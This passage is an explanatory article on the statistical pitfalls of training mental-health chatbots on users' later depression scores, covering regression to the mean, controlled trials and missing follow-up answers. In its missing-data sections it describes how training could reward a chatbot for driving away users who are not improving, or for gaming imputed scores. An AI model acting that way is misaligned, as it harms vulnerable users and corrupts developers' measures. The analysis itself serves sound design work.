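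The team trained a model to sort therapists' statements into 24 categories, then tested whether the amount of each was associated with reliable improvement. More use of "change methods", the cognitive and behavioural techniques of CBT, was associated with 1.11 times the odds of improvement, and more talk unrelated to therapy with 0.89 times the odds. If half of patients would otherwise improve, those ratios correspond to improvement rates of about 53% and 47%. The differences are small but clear, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.06 to 1.17 and 0.85 to 0.92.

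The study found a plausible signal in real transcripts, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from later scores. But finding it took nearly 15,000 patients, even with only 24 broad categories totaled over whole courses of treatment. The study also can't establish cause, because therapists may use more change methods with patients who are already doing well and spend more time on other matters with patients who are avoiding the work.

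*Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* (Imel, Tanana and colleagues, 2024) covered more than ten times as many people, with 166,644 clients of the text-based service Talkspace. These clients and their 4,973 therapists exchanged 20.6 million messages. A model classified the messages by topic and by the therapist's technique, and the team measured how strongly these features together correlated with three outcomes. The square of each correlation is the share of variation in that outcome that the features explain.

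| Outcome | Correlation with content | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with treatment | 0.46 | 21% |
| Weeks in counselling | 0.43 | 18% |
| Change in PHQ-8 score | 0.13 | 1.7% |

The content of the conversations explained about twelve times as much of the variation in satisfaction as in symptom change. This helps explain why developers prefer to train on ratings and retention, which vary much more visibly with what a chatbot writes.

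Replacing the guess of 5% with 1.7% raises the number of users needed to judge one message from 78,000 to about 232,000. The true number could be lower, because sorting messages into categories discards details of wording and timing that could matter, or higher, because part of the association could come from clients with different problems receiving different kinds of message.

Other research has found stronger links between conversations and symptoms. In *Machine learning based prediction of client distress from session recordings*, Kuo, Tanana and colleagues (2024) used 2,630 recordings to predict clients' symptoms at the following session, with a correlation of 0.32. But a client who sounds depressed this week will probably score as depressed next week, whatever the therapist does. A developer could therefore use such a model to estimate how a client is doing, but not to identify which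 message helped.

Even the effect of a message on the next reply seems to be small. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 119,233 client statements from 1,573 sessions with 37 clients. When therapists showed more empathy or asked more exploratory questions, clients disclosed slightly more in their next turn. The standardised association, which can be read much like a correlation, was 0.086 for each. A single message would presumably have a much smaller effect on a questionnaire six weeks later.

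An immediate signal is far easier to collect, though harder to interpret. By the same formula, an association of 0.086 takes about 1,060 exchanges to detect, which a few heavy users could provide, although exchanges with the same person aren't independent. Chen and colleagues also found that empathy and exploration went with more sadness, anxiety and fear in the client's next reply, and with less enjoyment. A chatbot rewarded for cheerful replies from clients would therefore learn to avoid both, while one rewarded for disclosure would learn to use them. Nobody measured whether the clients who disclosed more later felt better.

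### Fewer choices and faster rewards

Reinforcement learning has already guided treatment for real patients in systems that choose among a few options and get feedback within days. The best-tested example is a programme for chronic back pain that John Piette and colleagues evaluated in 2022. They randomly assigned 278 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to one of two ten-week forms of CBT for pain. The comparison group was offered a 45-minute telephone session with a therapist every week. In the other group, the system recommended each week a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or an automated message from a therapist.

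Piette, Thomas and colleagues (2023) later explained in *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* that the reward came from patients' daily reports of their step counts and of how much pain interfered with their lives. The team put 1.4 times as many patients in the adaptive group as in the comparison group to give the system more to learn from. The adaptive group had about 160 patients and 1,600 weekly decisions, each with three options and feedback within days.

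Neuroscience News, which reprinted the trial's abstract, gives these results:

| Result | Adaptive programme | Standard telephone CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% |
| Meaningful improvement in disability at six months | 37% | 19% |
| Meaningful improvement in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% |

Average disability on a 24-point scale was 0.72 points lower in the adaptive group at three months and 1.24 points lower at six. Because these differences were small, the trial could establish only that the adaptive programme was no worse. The programme used less than half as much therapist time.

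The main outcome was a disability questionnaire that the system didn't use as a reward, so the result can't be explained only by the system learning to raise its own score. But the trial compared two whole programmes, and patients in the adaptive group also reported their condition every day and had shorter sessions, which may have been easier to keep up. The trial had no group in which the programme picked among the three options at random, and such a group might have done as well.

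In a 2023 study, Piette and colleagues examined how a system called PowerED learned to choose between types of phone call. The 228 patients had visited an emergency department with pain and reported misusing opioid painkillers. Every week for twelve weeks, PowerED chose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a 20-minute call with a counsellor. The reward was based on a risk score from 1 (best) to 7, which the system calculated from patients' answers to questions in automated calls, such as whether they had taken more medication than prescribed.

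PowerED used a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that predicts the reward for each option from what it knows about the patient. It treats each decision separately, which avoids most of the credit assignment problem because each week's score follows one choice. At first the system chose each option equally often. As it gained experience over 2,438 decisions, the share of live calls fell from 33.5% to 16.4%. Among patients who started at highest risk, the average risk score fell from an estimated 2.3 for those treated at the start of the study to 1.3 after 120 weeks of enrolment.

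These figures are weaker evidence than the back pain trial because the analysis left out the control group, so other changes over those years, which included the COVID-19 pandemic, could have affected them. Patients answered only 51% of the automated calls, and the team thought some patients under-reported their risks. About 81% of the weekly scores were already the best possible, which left the system little to learn from. Its designers also had it choose an automated call whenever it predicted equal benefit, which partly explains the decline in live calls.

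Of these systems, the one in *pH-RL* (el Hassouni, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2021) is the closest to a mental health chatbot. It added reinforcement learning to MoodBuster, an app with an online course for low mood. Three times a day, it sent an encouraging, informative or affirming message, or none. The reward combined the share of messages a user read with how often they rated their mood. The system was therefore rewarded when users recorded a mood, however bad, and not for helping them feel better.

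The team tested it for three weeks on 27 colleagues, students and friends, whom they hadn't selected for depression. The system chose messages at random in the first week, then updated its policy every night. The average reward fell from 0.98 in the first week to 0.83 in the second and 0.77 in the third. Excluding inactive users raised the last two figures to 1.20 and 1.16, and el Hassouni and colleagues concluded that the system increased use of the app. But the first week's figure included those users, so the comparison favours the later weeks. Some people had stopped using the app because the team told them to. The experiment shows that such a system can run in a real app, but not that it helps users.

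Wysa, which has an established mental health chatbot, may provide better evidence. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* is a protocol for randomised trials of adaptive support in Wysa's fully automated programme for chronic pain, and it contains no results.

A therapy chatbot could copy the design of these systems while keeping the PHQ-9 as its reward. Each week it might choose to focus on planning activities, solving a practical problem or supportive listening. Six weeks would contain six decisions instead of 500. If those six explained 5% of the variation in outcomes, judging one of them would take about 940 users. If they explained only 1%, it would take about 4,700, which is still feasible for a popular app. The developer could use Ruth's later score to help decide whether week three should be about activities or listening.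 Deciding how the chatbot should answer when she cancels dinner would still require clinicians' judgement or some faster signal.

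## How much of the improvement would have happened without the chatbot

Ruth's score fell by 6 points in six weeks, but it might have fallen without the chatbot. She may have installed the app during an unusually bad fortnight, or her depression may already have been lifting. Expecting help may also have made her feel better, in which case a different app could have done just as much for her. A developer who rewards the chatbot for all 6 points may be rewarding it for improvement it didn't cause.

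### Regression to the mean

A PHQ-9 score reflects a person's usual level of symptoms, anything unusual about the last two weeks, and measurement error. Among people with high scores, more have just had an unusually bad two weeks than an unusually good two weeks. Their next scores therefore tend to be closer to average even without treatment, which is called regression to the mean.

Its size depends on r, the correlation between first and later scores when people get no treatment. If a group's average and spread stay the same, the best straight-line prediction puts a person's later score r times as far from the group's average as the first score was. So

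expected fall = (1 − r) × (first score − group average).

Ash's users had an average first score of about 15.5. If the average in the general population is 3, they started 12.5 points above it. If the correlation between first and later scores is 0.8, the expected fall from regression to the mean alone is 0.2 × 12.5 = 2.5 points. If the correlation is 0.6, the expected fall is 0.4 × 12.5 = 5 points, which is as much as researchers usually require for a meaningful change.

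The lower correlation is probably more realistic for a six-week gap. The PHQ-9's reliability of 0.84 comes from answers given within 48 hours of each other, and people's symptoms change more over longer periods. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants in Digital-Based Psychological Intervention* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) combined the control groups of 107 trials and assumed a correlation of 0.59, taken from earlier research.

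The choice of group matters just as much. The averages in this table are illustrative:

| Group that users come from | Group average | Expected fall from 15.5 if r = 0.8 | Expected fall from 15.5 if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| People who answer an advertisement for a mental health app | 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| People seeking treatment for depression | 13 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

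The best reference group is everyone who would have joined if there had been no minimum score. The general population would be the right group if a company had tested adults at random and enrolled the high scorers, but Ash's users came forward themselves, and many probably have more symptoms than average all year round. Someone whose usual score is 13 won't drift down to 3. A developer also can't use the average of the people who did join, because the minimum has already raised it. Putting that average, 15.5, into the formula would give an expected fall of zero.

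The formula also assumes that the group's average score stays constant, which is doubtful because people tend to seek help when they feel worst. The whole group's scores are likely to fall afterwards, so the smaller figures in the table may underestimate how much users would improve on their own.

Scores can fall even among patients who notice no change. *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory* analysed three trials of depression treatments. The trials used the Beck inventory, which is scored from 0 to 63, rather than the PHQ-9. Patients who said they felt "the same" had still improved by an average of 6.4 points in two of the trials and 4.4 in the other. The paper discusses regression to the mean as an explanation, because the trials' entry rules favoured people with high scores.

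### Natural recovery and the expectation of help

Episodes of depression often end without treatment. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies*, a review mainly about brain injury, describes a meta-analysis by Posternak and Miller of people on waiting lists for depression treatment. Their symptoms decreased by 10 to 15% over 2 to 20 weeks, which would be about 2 points for Ruth, and about 20% of them recovered. Tong and colleagues cite a review by Whiteford and colleagues in which 53% of people with untreated depression recovered within a year.

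Natural recovery differs from regression to the mean in that the person's usual level of symptoms improves. The two are hard to separate in practice, and waiting-list figures include both. A developer rarely needs to separate them, since the chatbot caused neither.

The effect of expecting help is different because it depends on Ruth having an app. She may feel more hopeful simply because she has done something about her depression. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't help identify which messages worked, since any app she believed in might have had the same effect. The effect of expectation may also be large. Tong and colleagues cite an analysis of supportive face-to-face therapy by Cuijpers and colleagues, which attributed nearly a third of the improvement to natural recovery and nearly half to factors that different therapies share, such as attention, support and expectation, leaving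 only about a fifth for the specific techniques.

A trial with a waiting list can't isolate the effect of expectation, because people on the list know they aren't getting the treatment yet. Some researchers also suspect that being on a waiting list makes people improve less than they otherwise would. Tong and colleagues found that people on waiting lists had improved by 0.29 standard deviations after 9 to 24 weeks, and argued that this refutes the suspicion. But those people might have improved more if nobody had promised them treatment later.

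### Ash's users

Slingshot's study of Ash had no control group, so all of these causes could have contributed to its results. The latest version, Hull and colleagues' *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, follows 299 US adults for up to a year. The company recruited them through ads on Meta's platforms. Participants had to score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7, which makes regression to the mean likely. They also had to complete at least one follow-up, and excluding people who completed none could also bias the results.

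Participants' average PHQ-9 score was 15.45 at the start and 10.21 among the 159 who answered after ten weeks, a fall of about 5.2 points. The effect size was roughly 0.93 standard deviations for the PHQ-9 and 0.79 for the GAD-7.

Hull and colleagues acknowledge that natural recovery or a placebo effect may explain some of the improvement. But they argue that the improvement exceeded three benchmarks from earlier research: a 16% reduction in symptoms in the control groups of therapy trials, a placebo effect of 0.28 standard deviations for digital treatments, and a natural recovery rate of 12.5%.

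The 16% figure supports part of their argument. For users who started at 15.45, a 16% improvement would be 2.5 points, compared with the observed 5.2. But by this comparison, almost half of the improvement still came from something other than Ash.

The 12.5% figure is harder to use because it is the share of people who recovered, so it can't be compared directly with 0.93, which is an average change. The share also depends heavily on how long researchers wait, as the estimates of 20% within 20 weeks and 53% within a year show.

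The placebo figure is lower than what Tong and colleagues found in control groups, especially after the first few months:

| Time since the first score | Ash users' improvement in standard deviations | Control groups' improvement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (controls: up to 8 weeks) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10 weeks (controls: 9 to 24 weeks) | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 6 months (controls: 25 to 48 weeks) | 0.86 | 0.81 |
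| 12 months (controls: over 48 weeks) | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Ash's users had improved much more than the control groups at six weeks, but by six months the control groups had nearly caught up. The comparison is rough because the studies recruited different people and may have calculated standard deviations differently. Many people in the control groups also received ordinary care or did some other activity, while 24% of Ash's users were in therapy and 37% took psychiatric medication. The table is consistent with Ash speeding up an improvement that would have happened anyway, which would still matter a lot to someone who is depressed.

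The timing of the improvement also doesn't show whether the chatbot caused it. According to the paper's statistical model, PHQ-9 scores fell by about 2.7 points more in the first two weeks than in either of the next two two-week periods. Since the total fall by week six was 4.7 points, roughly 3.4 points came in the first two weeks. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because people who first filled in the form after an unusually bad two weeks would tend to score lower the next time. Early hope or a chatbot that works quickly would also produce it.

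If Ash caused the improvement, one might expect people who used it more to improve more. Hull and colleagues sorted users into three groups by how their symptoms and social lives changed. Heavier use was associated with more improvement in the two groups that improved, but with less improvement in the third, which contained 57% of users. Weighted by group size, the three associations nearly cancel out. They are also hard to interpret because the groups were defined by users' results.

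### Trials with a control group

In a randomised trial, regression to the mean and natural recovery should affect both groups equally, so the difference between the groups excludes them. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) describes such a trial, run by Therabot's developers. Like Slingshot, they recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, reports that the trial's measures included the PHQ-9.

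In a newer trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires with no chatbot. Unlike Therabot's developers, they didn't select people for high scores, and they excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

| Trial | Weeks | PHQ-9 fall without a chatbot | PHQ-9 fall with a chatbot | Difference |
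|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, participants with depression | 4 | 2.63 | 6.13 | 3.50 |
| Therabot, participants with depression | 8 | 4.22 | 7.93 | 3.71 |
| ChatMind | 3 | −0.64 | 2.03 | 2.67 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | −0.64 | 1.83 | 2.47 |

After eight weeks in the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as the chatbot's users. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the group without a chatbot got very slightly worse. Regression to the mean can explain this contrast, because it lowers a group's average score only if the researchers selected its members for high scores.

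The Therabot trial gives another way to estimate Ash's effect. If Ash's users would have improved by 4.2 points on their own, as Therabot's waiting list did, then Ash contributed only about 1 of their 5.2 points. With the 16% figure that Hull and colleagues prefer, Ash contributed about 2.8. People in the Therabot trial had to meet clinical criteria for depression, so their scores may have had more room to fall. Without a control group for Ash, we cannot know which estimate is closer.

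Both trials suggest that chatbots can reduce depression scores over a few weeks. But participants knew whether they had a chatbot, so expectation could account for some of the difference. The trial by Kuta and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this, because ChatGPT did almost as well as a chatbot built for therapy. The trial was too small to rule out a difference of more than 2 points between the chatbots, and about 37% of participants didn't complete the final questionnaire. Neither chatbot significantly reduced anxiety.

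*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish on 486 students at three US institutions. Half had the app for six weeks and half were on a waiting list. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The students weren't selected for high scores, so they had less room to improve than people seeking treatment, and they used the app lightly.

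Flourish did improve some other measures, and these results show how misleading a study without a control group can be. On a scale of positive emotions from 0 to 36, the app's users rose only from 18.93 to 19.38, which looks like almost no benefit. But the waiting list fell from 18.48 to 17.21 over the term, so the users' change was 1.7 points better. Ratings of sadness and depressed mood fell by 0.17 points among the app's users, which would look like a small success without the waiting list, where they fell by 0.26.

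*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, which found a modest average benefit. Depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more with the AI than without it, or about 1 point on the PHQ-9. With a more cautious statistical method, the range of plausible effects included zero. The effect on anxiety wasn't significant, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a separate trial that found no reduction in depression or anxiety over a year among new and expectant mothers with access to a chatbot.

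*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations more than little or no help did. It found no reliable advantage in two comparisons with another conversational program. Having something to talk to may account for much of the benefit, but two comparisons are too few to be sure.

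### What this means for training

Improvement that would happen with any version of a chatbot doesn't affect a fair comparison between versions. Suppose users' scores would fall by 4 points without a chatbot, and that version A lowers them by 1 more point and version B by 2 more. In a randomised trial, scores would fall by 5 points with A and 6 with B, so the difference would still be 1 point. The effect of users' expectations also cancels out, as long as they don't know which version they have.

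Comparing two versions of a chatbot cancels out the improvement that would have happened anyway, but it can't show whether either version helps. If neither did, both groups would still improve by 4 points, and the developer could spend years choosing among ineffective chatbots that all show large average improvements. To check for this, the developer needs to include a group without the chatbot, at least occasionally.

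Subtracting an expected score removes much of the predictable improvement. In the earlier example, it reduced Ruth's reward from 6 to 2. The developer doesn't need to know how much of her expected 4-point fall comes from regression, recovery, expectation or the chatbot's average effect, because the prediction is based on past users' scores, which reflect all four.

#### Copying the conversations with the best results

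A developer might try the simpler method of fine-tuning the model on transcripts from the users whose scores fell furthest. This needs only an archive of conversations and questionnaires, but it can train the model to imitate conversations that did not cause the improvement.

Suppose 100 users have a first score of 20 and another 100 have a first score of 10. They come from a population with an average score of 7.5, and the correlation between first and later scores is 0.6. Without any help, those who start at 20 would improve by 0.4 × 12.5 = 5 points and those who start at 10 by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 point. The chatbot mostly offers sympathy to users who start at 20 and mostly helps users who start at 10 plan activities. Planning lowers anyone's score by 1 extra point, while sympathy has no effect.

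| First score | What the chatbot mainly did | Users | Symptom change | Change compared with others who had the same first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Sympathy | 80 | 5 | −0.2 |
| 20 | Planning | 20 | 6 | +0.8 |
| 10 | Sympathy | 20 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 10 | Planning | 80 | 2 | +0.2 |

The developer trains the chatbot on the 100 transcripts with the largest improvement in symptoms. All of them come from users who started with a score of 20, and 80 of them consist mainly of sympathy. If the model copies this mixture with everyone, the share of users who get help with planning drops from 50% to 20%, and users' average benefit from the chatbot drops from 0.5 to 0.2 points.

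Subtracting the expected score corrects the mistake. On average, users who started at 20 improved by 5.2 points and those who started at 10 improved by 1.8. The last column of the table shows how much each result differed from the average for that starting score. The 100 users who did better than expected are exactly the ones who got help with planning, so training the model to imitate their transcripts would correctly teach it to help with planning.

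The policy-gradient method described earlier would also favour planning, even without an expected score, because it accounts for how likely the model was to choose each approach with a particular user. For users who started at 20, planning had a probability of 20%, so each planning conversation counts +0.8 towards planning and each sympathetic one counts −0.2. Multiplying by the rewards gives 20 × 6 × 0.8 − 80 × 5 × 0.2 = +16. For users who started at 10, planning had a probability of 80%, and the total is 80 × 2 × 0.2 − 20 × 1 × 0.8 = +16. The method in effect compares planning with sympathy among similar users, whereas imitation copies whatever was common in the selected transcripts.

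Real data are much noisier than this example. Even if every user had the same first score, the transcripts with the best results would mostly come from users whose scores improved largely for reasons other than the chatbot's messages. Suppose symptom change follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points. The top 10% of users would improve by about 10.5 points more than average. If the chatbot's messages explain 5% of the variation, as in the earlier illustration, they account for about 0.5 of those 10.5 points (0.05 × 10.5). The rest might come from a new job, the end of an argument, or a first form filled in on a terrible day. The fine-tuned model would therefore fall far short of reproducing the extra 10.5 points.

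As with imitation, a reward model that predicts symptom change could learn to rate conversations with severely depressed users highly because their scores tend to fall a lot afterward. Training it to predict how much the later score differs from the expected score would reduce this error. The developer would also have to keep the chatbot from influencing the first form, since a higher first score makes the same later score look like a greater success.

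#### Comparing versions with different users

A similar mistake can occur when versions reach different people. Suppose a company releases version B alongside an advertising campaign aimed at people in severe distress. B's users start at 18 on average and improve by 6 points, while A's users started at 13 and improved by 4. With the same group average of 7.5 and correlation of 0.6, the formula predicts falls of 4.2 points for B's users and 2.2 for A's. Regression to the mean could explain the entire 2-point difference in improvement.

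An expected score based on the first form would correct for this, but not for differences that the form doesn't measure. Patients in the three trials in the Beck Depression Inventory paper started with similar average scores, but during the first follow-up period scores fell by about 15 points in two trials and 10 in the other. In the trial with the smaller fall, 59% of patients had been depressed for more than two years, compared with fewer than 15% in the others. The trials also tested different treatments, so the length of the illness may not explain the whole gap. But a version of a chatbot that attracted people with long-standing depression could look worse than another version even if it helped its users more.

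A developer could ask users how long they have been depressed and include the answer in the expected score. But users of different versions will always differ in other ways, such as the time of year they started or their reason for downloading the app. Randomly assigning new users to versions during the same weeks balances all these differences on average, including those nobody thought to ask about.

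## Who is missing from the later scores

Random assignment makes the users of two versions similar at the start. But the developer gets later scores only from users who fill in the second form, which Ruth has always done so far but many users wouldn't. If version B drives away the people it fails to help and version A doesn't, B's average symptom change will look better even if both versions help equally.

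### How many people stop answering

Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2020), in *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies*, combined data on 109,914 people in eight US studies run through smartphone apps. They measured how long participants kept doing the studies' tasks in the first twelve weeks. The median across the eight studies was 5.5 days, and the medians of individual studies ranged from 2 to 26 days. The largest, a study of antidepressants with 42,704 participants, had a median of 2 days.

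Seven of the eight studies only observed participants, who therefore had less reason to stay than people getting help. Participants with the condition under study stayed for a median of 13 days, compared with 6 for those without it. In two studies, patients referred by their clinician stayed for 44 days, compared with 4 for those who signed up on their own. Most users of a chatbot like Ash sign up on their own.

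Treatment trials lose many people too. In *Internet-Delivered Interpersonal Psychotherapy Versus Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, only 30% of the 1,843 participants completed the questionnaires at the end. Of those who dropped out, 96% gave no reason.

### Three kinds of missing answer

The harm from missing scores depends on why they are missing. Suppose a server fault deletes one form in ten, regardless of who sent it. Ruth's score is as likely to be lost as anyone else's, so the developer has fewer scores, but their average isn't skewed towards any group. Statisticians call these scores missing completely at random.

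Answers are called "missing at random" when the chance of answering depends only on things the developer has recorded. Users who start at 16, like Ruth, might answer half as often as users who start at 8. But among those who start at 16 and use the chatbot equally often, people who improved answer as often as people who didn't. The plain average is misleading, but the developer can correct it by comparing users with the same starting score and usage.

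Suppose Ruth and another user both started with a PHQ-9 score of 16 and had twenty sessions. Ruth feels better and fills in the later form, while the other user feels as bad as ever and can't face its nine questions. Their records up to then look the same, so only the symptoms the form would have measured explain why one answered and the other didn't. Statisticians call such answers "missing not at random."

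In symbols, let O = 1 if a user answers, let X be everything the developer has recorded about her, and let Y be her symptom change. Answers are missing at random if

P(O = 1 | X, Y) = P(O = 1 | X),

and missing not at random if Y still makes a difference once X is known. The developer can't check this equation with the scores already collected, because it concerns the Y of people who didn't answer. Somebody has to find those people and ask them.

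### What happened to the people who stopped

*Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults* (Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two trials of smartphone apps for depression with about 2,200 participants. Half never completed another questionnaire after the first set, although the trials paid people to take part. Among the rest, those whose PHQ-9 score had fallen by at least 5 points kept filling in the form for a median of 70 days, compared with 49 days for the others. At any given time, the improved group was about 22% less likely to stop.

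Part of this gap may come from measuring improvement by the last form each person completed. Someone who improves by half a point a week needs ten weeks to improve by 5 points, so she counts as unimproved if she stops answering in week seven. Hamitouche and colleagues acknowledge that some people who stopped early may have improved later.

Karin, Dear and colleagues (2018) had better evidence in *Wish You Were Here* because some of the missing people answered later. They studied 820 adults in three trials of an eight-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. At the end of the course, 138 people didn't complete the questionnaires, but 55 of them did three months later. The team compared these 55 people's real scores with estimates from various statistical methods.

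| Source of the score | Average PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|
| The 55 people's own answers | 8.1 |
| Assuming they did as well as everyone else | 5.9 |
| Adjusting for their first scores | 6.6 |
| Adjusting for first scores and lessons completed | 7.5 |
| Repeating each person's last known score | 10.0 |
| Repeating each person's first score | 13.8 |

These people had started at 13.7 and improved by 5.6 points, so their missing scores didn't mean that treatment had failed. But their first scores alone would have predicted an improvement of 7.1 points, to 6.6. They did about 1.5 points worse than expected, which is more than the difference a developer might hope to find between two good versions of a chatbot.

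Karin and colleagues conclude that the answers were missing at random once the first score and the number of lessons were known. They base this on 55 people, which is weak evidence because the group's true average score could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5 to 10.1. The other 83 answered neither time. They resembled the 55 in every recorded respect, but that doesn't rule out answers missing not at random, because those depend on something unrecorded.

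The same group repeated the analysis on 6,701 patients of an Australian online clinic, in *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy* (Karin, Crane and colleagues, 2021). This time 36% were missing at the end. The rate was 95% among patients who had completed only one lesson and 10% among those who had completed all five. Patients who answered averaged 6.3 on the PHQ-9. The estimated average for the missing patients was 8.8 after adjusting for lessons completed and first scores, and 13.1 assuming none of them had changed. Nobody traced the missing patients, so their actual average is unknown.

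In two small studies, researchers learned why people had left. *Neural correlates of weighted reward prediction error during reinforcement learning* reports that 11 of 37 people in an online self-help programme missed the final assessment, and that six of the 11 had deteriorated and needed further treatment. In *Usability, Acceptability, and Adherence to an Electronic Self-Monitoring System*, 11 of 45 patients with major depression dropped out, six of them because their depression got worse. But in *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Adults with Mild to Moderate Depression*, treated participants who started with higher scores were, if anything, slightly less likely to leave.

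One of Slingshot's studies of Ash included only new users who answered questions in the app both at the start and in week four, 1,284 people in all (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*). The questions covered life satisfaction, relationships, sleep and days spent outside the home, and average answers to all four improved. Life satisfaction, for example, rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10.

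These 1,284 users had opened Ash on a median of 19 days out of 28, compared with 11 days in a random sample of 1,000 people who were still using the app in week four. That sample also leaves out everyone who had already quit. More active days went with slightly better results, so the 1,284 probably did better than Ash's users in general. Van Swearingen and colleagues say that their sample favours people who stayed, and that those who left may have felt especially bad or especially well. The earlier Ash study by Hull and colleagues was less selective, but it also required at least one follow-up.

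### How training turns a bias into an incentive

In a study, missing answers make the result wrong. In training, they also give the model a reason to make more answers go missing.

Suppose that out of 100 users, half improve by 8 points and half don't improve at all, so the true average improvement is 4 points. If 80% of each group answers the later questionnaire, the developer sees 40 improvements of 8 points and 40 of 0, which also average 4. If 80% of the improved users answer but only 20% of the others do, the developer sees 40 improvements of 8 points and 10 of 0. The average rises to 6.4, even though no more users have improved. For the true average to be 6.4, the chatbot would have had to help 80 of the 100 users instead of 50.

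Subtracting an expected score doesn't correct for missing users, because leaving them out has the same effect as assuming each did exactly as well as expected. Suppose the expected improvement is 4 points, and each user who answers contributes +4 to training if they improved and −4 if they didn't. If 40 users from each group answer, the total is 40 × 4 − 40 × 4 = 0. If 30 of the unimproved users stop answering, the total becomes 40 × 4 − 10 × 4 = +120, and training reinforces whatever the chatbot did to make them stop.

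The model can drive away users who aren't improving without planning to. It might answer a user's fifth week of "no better" with the same breathing exercise as before, until she gives up. It might also suggest that she see a human therapist. That could be excellent advice, but if she then deletes the app, the reward would favour it because her later scores are missing, whether or not it helped her.

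Chatbots can affect who completes later questionnaires. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports a trial of 285 participants in which significantly more people dropped out of the chatbot group than the control group by the one-month follow-up. Those who dropped out had started with higher depression and anxiety scores. The review *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* mentions two trials in which dropout rates differed between the groups by 34 and 24 percentage points.

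It may be easier for a model to learn to influence who stays in therapy than who recovers, because the content of conversations in the Talkspace study was much more closely related to how long clients stayed than to how much their symptoms changed.

### Remedies and how training could defeat them

#### Weighting the answers

A developer can weight each answer by one divided by the probability of receiving it. In the example where most unimproved users don't answer, each improved user's answer would count 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times and each unimproved user's answer 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times. The 50 answers would then represent 50 improved and 50 unimproved users, and the average would again be 4.

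But the developer doesn't know which of the users who didn't answer failed to improve, and has to estimate the probabilities from records such as first scores and numbers of sessions. This works if the answers are missing at random, given those records. If the records don't help predict who improved, all 50 answers get a weight of 2 and the average stays at 6.4. Training would then favour losing unimproved users in ways that can't be detected from the records.

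Weighting also requires that every kind of user has some chance of answering, and its estimates become unstable when that chance is small. In the Australian clinic, about 5% of patients who had completed one lesson answered, so each patient who answered would have to represent about 20.

#### Filling in the missing scores

Imputation replaces each missing score with a prediction based on similar people who answered. Karin and colleagues adjusted their estimates this way, and the results came close to the real scores when the method used both first scores and lessons. The usual versions of imputation again assume that answers are missing at random. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* acknowledges that this assumption may have been false in its trial, which relied on it and lost half of its participants by the first session.

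A developer who estimated the missing scores from conversations would face the problems of rewarding a prediction. For example, if people who complete more lessons get better predicted scores, training could teach the chatbot to improve Ruth's predicted score by hurrying her through the lessons before she quits.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) offers a method for handling answers that are missing not at random. It uses information that keeps arriving after someone stops answering, such as the laboratory results hospitals record for patients who skip questionnaires. For a chatbot, the information could come from a fitness tracker. In *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns*, a study of depression with 614 participants, 44.6% of the people who stopped completing surveys after eight weeks kept sharing tracker data, for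 an average of 42 weeks.

Suppose that, among users who answer, 70% of those who improved by 8 points and 30% of those who didn't improve are walking more than before. The developer looks for two numbers, one for walking more (m) and one for not walking more (n), that give the right average in both groups:

0.7m + 0.3n = 8
0.3m + 0.7n = 0

The solution is m = 14 and n = −6. These values are absurd as estimates for one person, but their errors cancel out over a group. In the example, 10 of the 50 silent users improved and 40 didn't, so on average 19 of them walk more and 31 don't. Their total is 19 × 14 − 31 × 6 = 80, which equals 10 improvements of 8 points. Adding the 320 points from the users who answered gives 400, or an average of 4.

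The method assumes that walking is related to symptom change in the same way among silent users as among those who answer. Wei and colleagues tested it on simulated data and hospital records of patients with sepsis, and they used it to evaluate policies, not to train them. It could be fragile in training, because persuading one silent user to walk more would raise the total by 20 points, while a real improvement would raise it by 8.

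#### Giving silence a fixed score

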